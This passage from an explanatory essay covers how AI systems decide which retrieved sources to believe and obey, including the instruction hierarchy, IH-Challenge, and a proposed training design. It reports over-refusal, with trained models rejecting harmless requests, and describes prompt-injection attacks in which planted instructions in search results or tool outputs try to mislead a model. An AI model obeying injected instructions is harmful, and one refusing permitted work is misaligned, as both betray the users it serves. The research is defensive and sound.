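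With an open model of 8 billion parameters, the check on quotations rejected correct values that the model had failed to quote exactly, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone. The check can also pass a wrong value if its quotation is genuine. The design did better in a test on 100 agreements made up of 376 documents. A model working alone at a low effort setting gave a complete and exact list for none of six questions, while the combined system answered all ten of its questions correctly. Reading the documents had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. These tests measured the whole extraction process, so they do not show how much the rule about kinds of document contributed.

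### Rejecting claims after the model has written them

A program can also let the model read everything and then check the model's draft. It would classify each sentence by the type of claim it makes and reject the sentence if the cited source has no authority on that type. For example, it would reject "the newer drug works better" if the sentence cited the press release, but accept "the company says that the newer drug works better" with the same citation. DrugAudit's test for acceptable sources could be the basis for such a filter, although the researchers used it only for scoring.

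The filter would have to check whether a source supports the claim, as well as what type of source it is. One of DrugAudit's measures counts a citation as grounded if it names an acceptable database, even if the database entry doesn't match the claim. Simple checks on wording can fail too. One of the programs by Handschuh and colleagues tests whether a reply contains the word for the decision, such as "admitted", and they warn that "not admitted" would pass.

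A late check also does not remove a source's residual influence on the rest of the draft. After the program deletes the sentence about superiority, the recommendation to switch may remain, with no citation for the program to examine. If the program asks for a new draft, the model may find a newspaper that reprinted the release and cite that instead.

### Misclassified claims

All of these controls depend on recognising what type of claim a sentence makes, and misclassifying a claim can do more harm than not using types. Suppose that half of the disputes in which B and C contradict A are about doses and half are about comparisons. If the program classifies every question correctly, it reaches the right answer 75% of the time with separate scores, compared with 65% with the averaged score. But if it mistakes a dose for a comparison, it rejects an answer that has an 89% chance of being right.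 The advantage of separate scores disappears once the program misclassifies about one question in five.

The program could use the averaged score whenever its confidence in a claim's type is low, which would give up part of the gain to avoid the worst mistakes. This helps less when a company words its claims to suit the rules. "In the 600-patient trial, symptoms fell by 40% on the new drug and 25% on the old one" reads like a detail of the trial, and a program could classify it as one with high confidence, although it amounts to a claim that the new drug is better.

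## Training models in whom to believe and whom to obey

A program outside the model can enforce limits by type of claim only if it classifies each claim correctly. Developers can also train limits into the model itself, and they have already done so for the authority to give instructions. The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text a model receives, to determine whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. Web pages and other retrieved text rank at the bottom. A model may accept a press release's statement that a trial enrolled 600 people, but it should not recommend the drug because the release contains an instruction to do so.

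### Answering as though the instruction were absent

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the application developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in search results or other tool outputs. The training data included lower-ranking instructions to follow as well as ones to ignore, because a model that obeyed only the developer would be of little use.

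To create examples of instructions the model should follow, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same response it would have given to the whole request.

To create examples of instructions a model should ignore, the researchers started with cases in which a model searched the web and answered a question. Another model inserted instructions into the search results and earned a reward when these misled the model it was attacking. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the original answer despite the inserted instructions.

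The original answer is like the verdict, in a jury experiment, of jurors who never heard the disputed item. Training on that answer rewards a model when the inserted instruction has no influence on its response. The rest of the page stays in the input, so the model can still use the facts there.

Sometimes a model has to process an instruction without obeying it. If the developer asks for a translation and the text contains an order, the model should translate the order. To get examples of this, the researchers warned a model not to follow instructions in the text and discarded the answers in which it followed them anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed. This can teach a model not to obey such instructions even without a warning, and the original warning only has to work some of the time.

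Training raised robustness to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including instructions in the output of tools other than a web browser. It also worked much better than a system message explaining the hierarchy, which is consistent with the mixed results of written warnings in the experiments on disregarding evidence. However, the trained model rejected more harmless requests on two tests designed to detect such refusals.

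### Developers' rules on retrieved text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 has six levels of authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority", the lowest level. The model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated authority to them, for example when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a company wiki.

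Even then, the page's authority is limited. In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker has altered the wiki to tell the model to disable two-factor authentication, and the model should check with the user before continuing. The page can direct routine steps but not steps that weaken security, so delegated authority already depends partly on content. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the same version lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the rules mention no change to the authority of tool outputs. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which has more to do with belief than obedience.

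Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's models, and end users. It should treat instructions in a shared email, a search result or a tool output as information. If an email contains instructions, Claude should take that into account when deciding what its principals would want, but should not simply carry them out. The document also gives some guidance on belief. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This guidance distinguishes between sources, but not between the claims of a single source.

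Models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the document as a whole.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the hierarchy before and after further training. Each training task starts with a high-priority instruction that a short Python program can check, such as writing in valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message that conflicts with that instruction, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers several times and earns a reward for each answer that passes the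 check.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model obeyed the wrong party. The researchers used programs as graders because a model being trained can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model grader.

GPT-5-Mini could still have earned rewards by refusing whenever a password came up. To prevent this, the researchers added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model trained only on instructions to reject. It was slightly more robust (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but it scored 83.1% instead of 95.0% on avoiding needless refusals and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness in safety tests.

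| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which people failed to break the hierarchy | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of instructions hidden in tool outputs | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

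The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. When people could keep refining their attacks for a cash bounty, they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, and on 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the replies. An attacking model became steadily more successful when the researchers trained it against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to them.

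The rule that Guo and colleagues used to define correct behaviour has a gap that matters for retrieved documents. Let *B* be the set of responses that all higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C* the set that the next instruction down allows. The model should then choose from

*B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and from *B* if they do not.

Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to prescribe, and a web page contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend the newer one. The sets overlap, because recommending the newer drug is one possible answer to the doctor's question. As written, the formula would let the page's instruction determine the answer. The *Model Spec* prevents this by giving tool outputs no authority by default, even when their instructions don't conflict with anything.

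Some researchers are adding more levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains LLMs to follow a five-level hierarchy and penalises more severe violations more heavily. More levels allow finer distinctions between parties, but the hierarchy still ranks each party as a whole.

### Why commands are easier to limit than claims

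Whether a model should follow instructions in a text depends mainly on where the text came from, which the application records automatically. In OpenAI's format, the application labels each message as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The author of a web page can't change that label. But no similar label marks self-serving claims, such as a company's claims about a drug it sells.

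The model still has to recognise an instruction, but its subject hardly matters. A web page has no more right to order a payment than a change of medicine, so one rule covers both. Limits on which claims the model should believe, however, have to vary with the source, the subject and the question. For example, a claim that a product is better than its rivals deserves much more weight in a regulator's review than in the maker's press release.

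The right response to an instruction without authority is also easier to define, because it is whatever the model would have answered without it. Weak evidence usually calls for a response somewhere between ignoring it and believing it. A program can check whether a reply reveals a PIN, but it can't check whether a press release should leave an agent 60% or 75% confident unless someone has already worked that out.

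A model can therefore follow the hierarchy perfectly and still mislead the doctor. It could ignore the line telling AI systems to recommend the drug, but believe the claim that the drug is superior and recommend it for that reason. If agents believe a company's advertising, the company can influence them without giving them instructions.

### Does a tool result make a claim more believable?

A source can rank low for giving orders without ranking low for giving information. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* tested how readily Claude Opus 5 adopted an unsupported claim in different kinds of message. Its author, Justin Bronder, was interested in agents that write notes to themselves. An agent might guess that a customer has a certain subscription and save the guess, which could come back from memory days later looking like an official record.

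In each trial, the model had to give the colour code assigned to an invented item, or abstain if it had no sufficient basis for an answer. The only evidence was a code planted in the conversation, which was usually wrong. These are the trials with a wrong code:

| Where the wrong code appeared | Study of 9 August | Study of 13 August | Study of 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
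| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain text in the user's message | Not tested | Not tested | 60 of 60 |

The first two studies suggest that the model gave tool results more weight than earlier statements from its own side. *The Instruction Hierarchy* sets roughly the reverse order for instructions, ranking model outputs above tool outputs. The difference is reasonable because a record can be better evidence than an unexplained remark, even though neither should be treated as an instruction.

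The 14 August study was a fairer comparison. The user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. The model adopted the planted code nearly every time, whichever record contained it, so the tool result had no advantage over text that the user had presented as relevant. But both rates were so close to 100% that the study could not have detected much of a difference.

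These results do not show that the model was gullible, because it had no evidence against the planted code and giving the code may have seemed the obvious way to complete the task. When Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking assignments in a separate run, the model used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time.

The model used the record's code in 18 of 36 trials when the record was labelled "unchecked" and in 25 of 36 when it was not. The label may have made the model slightly more cautious, but the difference could be chance, and the labelled record also differed in several other ways. The label did not reduce the adoption of wrong codes. When the planted code was correct, the model gave it in 3 of 12 trials with the label and 11 of 12 without. Because the model had no way to tell correct codes from wrong ones, it makes more sense to combine the trials than to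 conclude that the label made it reject only good evidence.

### Teaching a model which sources to believe

Models can learn from training data which sources are reliable without being told. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained models on statements about what invented names stood for. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and statements with the other did not. When the models were then trained on new statements with the same tags but no questions, they absorbed more from those with the reliable tag.

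This experiment concerns what a model learns from its training data, not how it weighs a document it has just retrieved. Each tag also had one level of reliability for one kind of statement, so a model could do well by giving each tag a single overall reliability score.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou et al., 2026) instead puts the evidence of reliability in the model's input, as a record of how other agents answered earlier questions, similar to the log of river forecasts in Guan's village. The model learns to use this record to decide which agents to trust on a new question. Such training could teach the model to trust agents by subject if each agent were good at some subjects and bad at others. If the good agents were good at everything, one score per agent would be enough.

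Training can also create trust that nobody intended, as when the small models that Song and colleagues trained came to favour one shop.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), short for "evidence-based reliability alignment", teaches a model when to answer and when to say that it doesn't know, rather than how to weigh sources. It sorts questions by whether the model can already answer them from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If either holds, training favours the correct answer over "I don't know". If neither does, training favours "I don't know" even over the correct answer, which would only be a lucky guess.

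The method also gives more weight to training examples in which memory and retrieval conflict. One component of the model judges from the question alone whether the answer has support, and another judges from the question and the passages together. Each divides its belief among "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

*κ* = *m*₁(supported) × *m*₂(unsupported) + *m*₁(unsupported) × *m*₂(supported),

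where *m*₁ is the belief formed without the passages and *m*₂ the belief formed with them. For example, if *m*₁ puts 0.7 on supported and 0.1 on unsupported, while *m*₂ puts 0.1 and 0.8, the conflict is 0.57. If *m*₂ were mostly uncertain, the conflict would be much smaller, and the example would get little extra weight.

On three sets of general questions, this raised a combined score for answering and abstaining above that of the best earlier method, from 0.465 to 0.545 with Qwen3 8B and from 0.524 to 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama abstained on more of the questions it could not answer, while Qwen abstained on fewer of them but answered many more questions correctly.

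None of this depends on who wrote a passage, so a press release and a regulator's review that contained the same answer would count equally. Shin and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the model's judgement about whether it can answer, not the trustworthiness of a source.

### A training design for claim-specific authority

None of these methods trains a model to trust a document on some claims but not others. The following design is a proposal, not a description of an experiment.

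The basic training unit would be a pair of questions about the same document, one on a claim the document can establish and one on a claim it can't. Further questions would stop the model from learning a simpler rule.

| Document | Question | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's press release | What did the company announce? | Reports the superiority claim as the company's |
| The maker's press release | Does the new drug work better? | Matches the answer given with only the superiority claim removed |
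| The maker's press release | Can the drug harm the liver? | Uses the admission about liver damage |
| A regulator's review with the same trial result | Does the new drug work better? | Uses the result |

The second row uses the method Wallace and colleagues used for inserted instructions, but applies it to a single claim and leaves the rest of the document in place. A model that distrusted everything from drug companies would fail the first and third rows, and one that distrusted every claim of superiority would fail the fourth. These three rows serve the same purpose as the harmless requests in *IH-Challenge*.

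Ignoring the superiority claim altogether is a simplification, because the claim is weak evidence and not worthless. A more exact version could ask the model for a probability and reward it according to what turned out to be true. Suppose that, among the training cases, 75% of such claims are correct. If the model answers with probability *p*, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), the average penalty is

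0.75 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.25 × *p*².

The penalty is 0.25 both if the model always believes the claim (*p* = 1) and if it ignores the claim and says 50%. It is lowest, at 0.1875, when the model says 75%. The model would therefore learn how much weight to give the claim without anyone specifying it.

To find out whether the model had learned a general skill, researchers would have to keep whole subjects out of the training data. They could train it on medicines, cars and household appliances, then test it on rented flats. If it had learned the general skill, it would rely on a lease for the rent but not for the statement that the flat is in excellent condition, whereas it would accept both if it had only learned to distrust the word "outperformed". The tests should also use new layouts, since some models keep to a limit in one format and break it in another.

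Some pairs should include a limit that goes against the usual pattern. For instance, the user might say that the website puts the wrong date on old press releases, so the model should not rely on a release for the date of the company's announcement. If the model still trusted the date, it would have learned a fixed idea of what press releases are good for instead of following the user's limit.

The hardest part would probably be finding training cases with known outcomes. Researchers could invent as many companies as they wanted, but the model would learn whatever accuracy they had assigned to those companies. Real press releases would give more realistic weights, but independent trials can take years to settle whether a drug is better, and by then a model may have learned the answer from its training data. Researchers could use releases whose claims were settled after the model's training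 data ended, but there might be few of these in any one subject.
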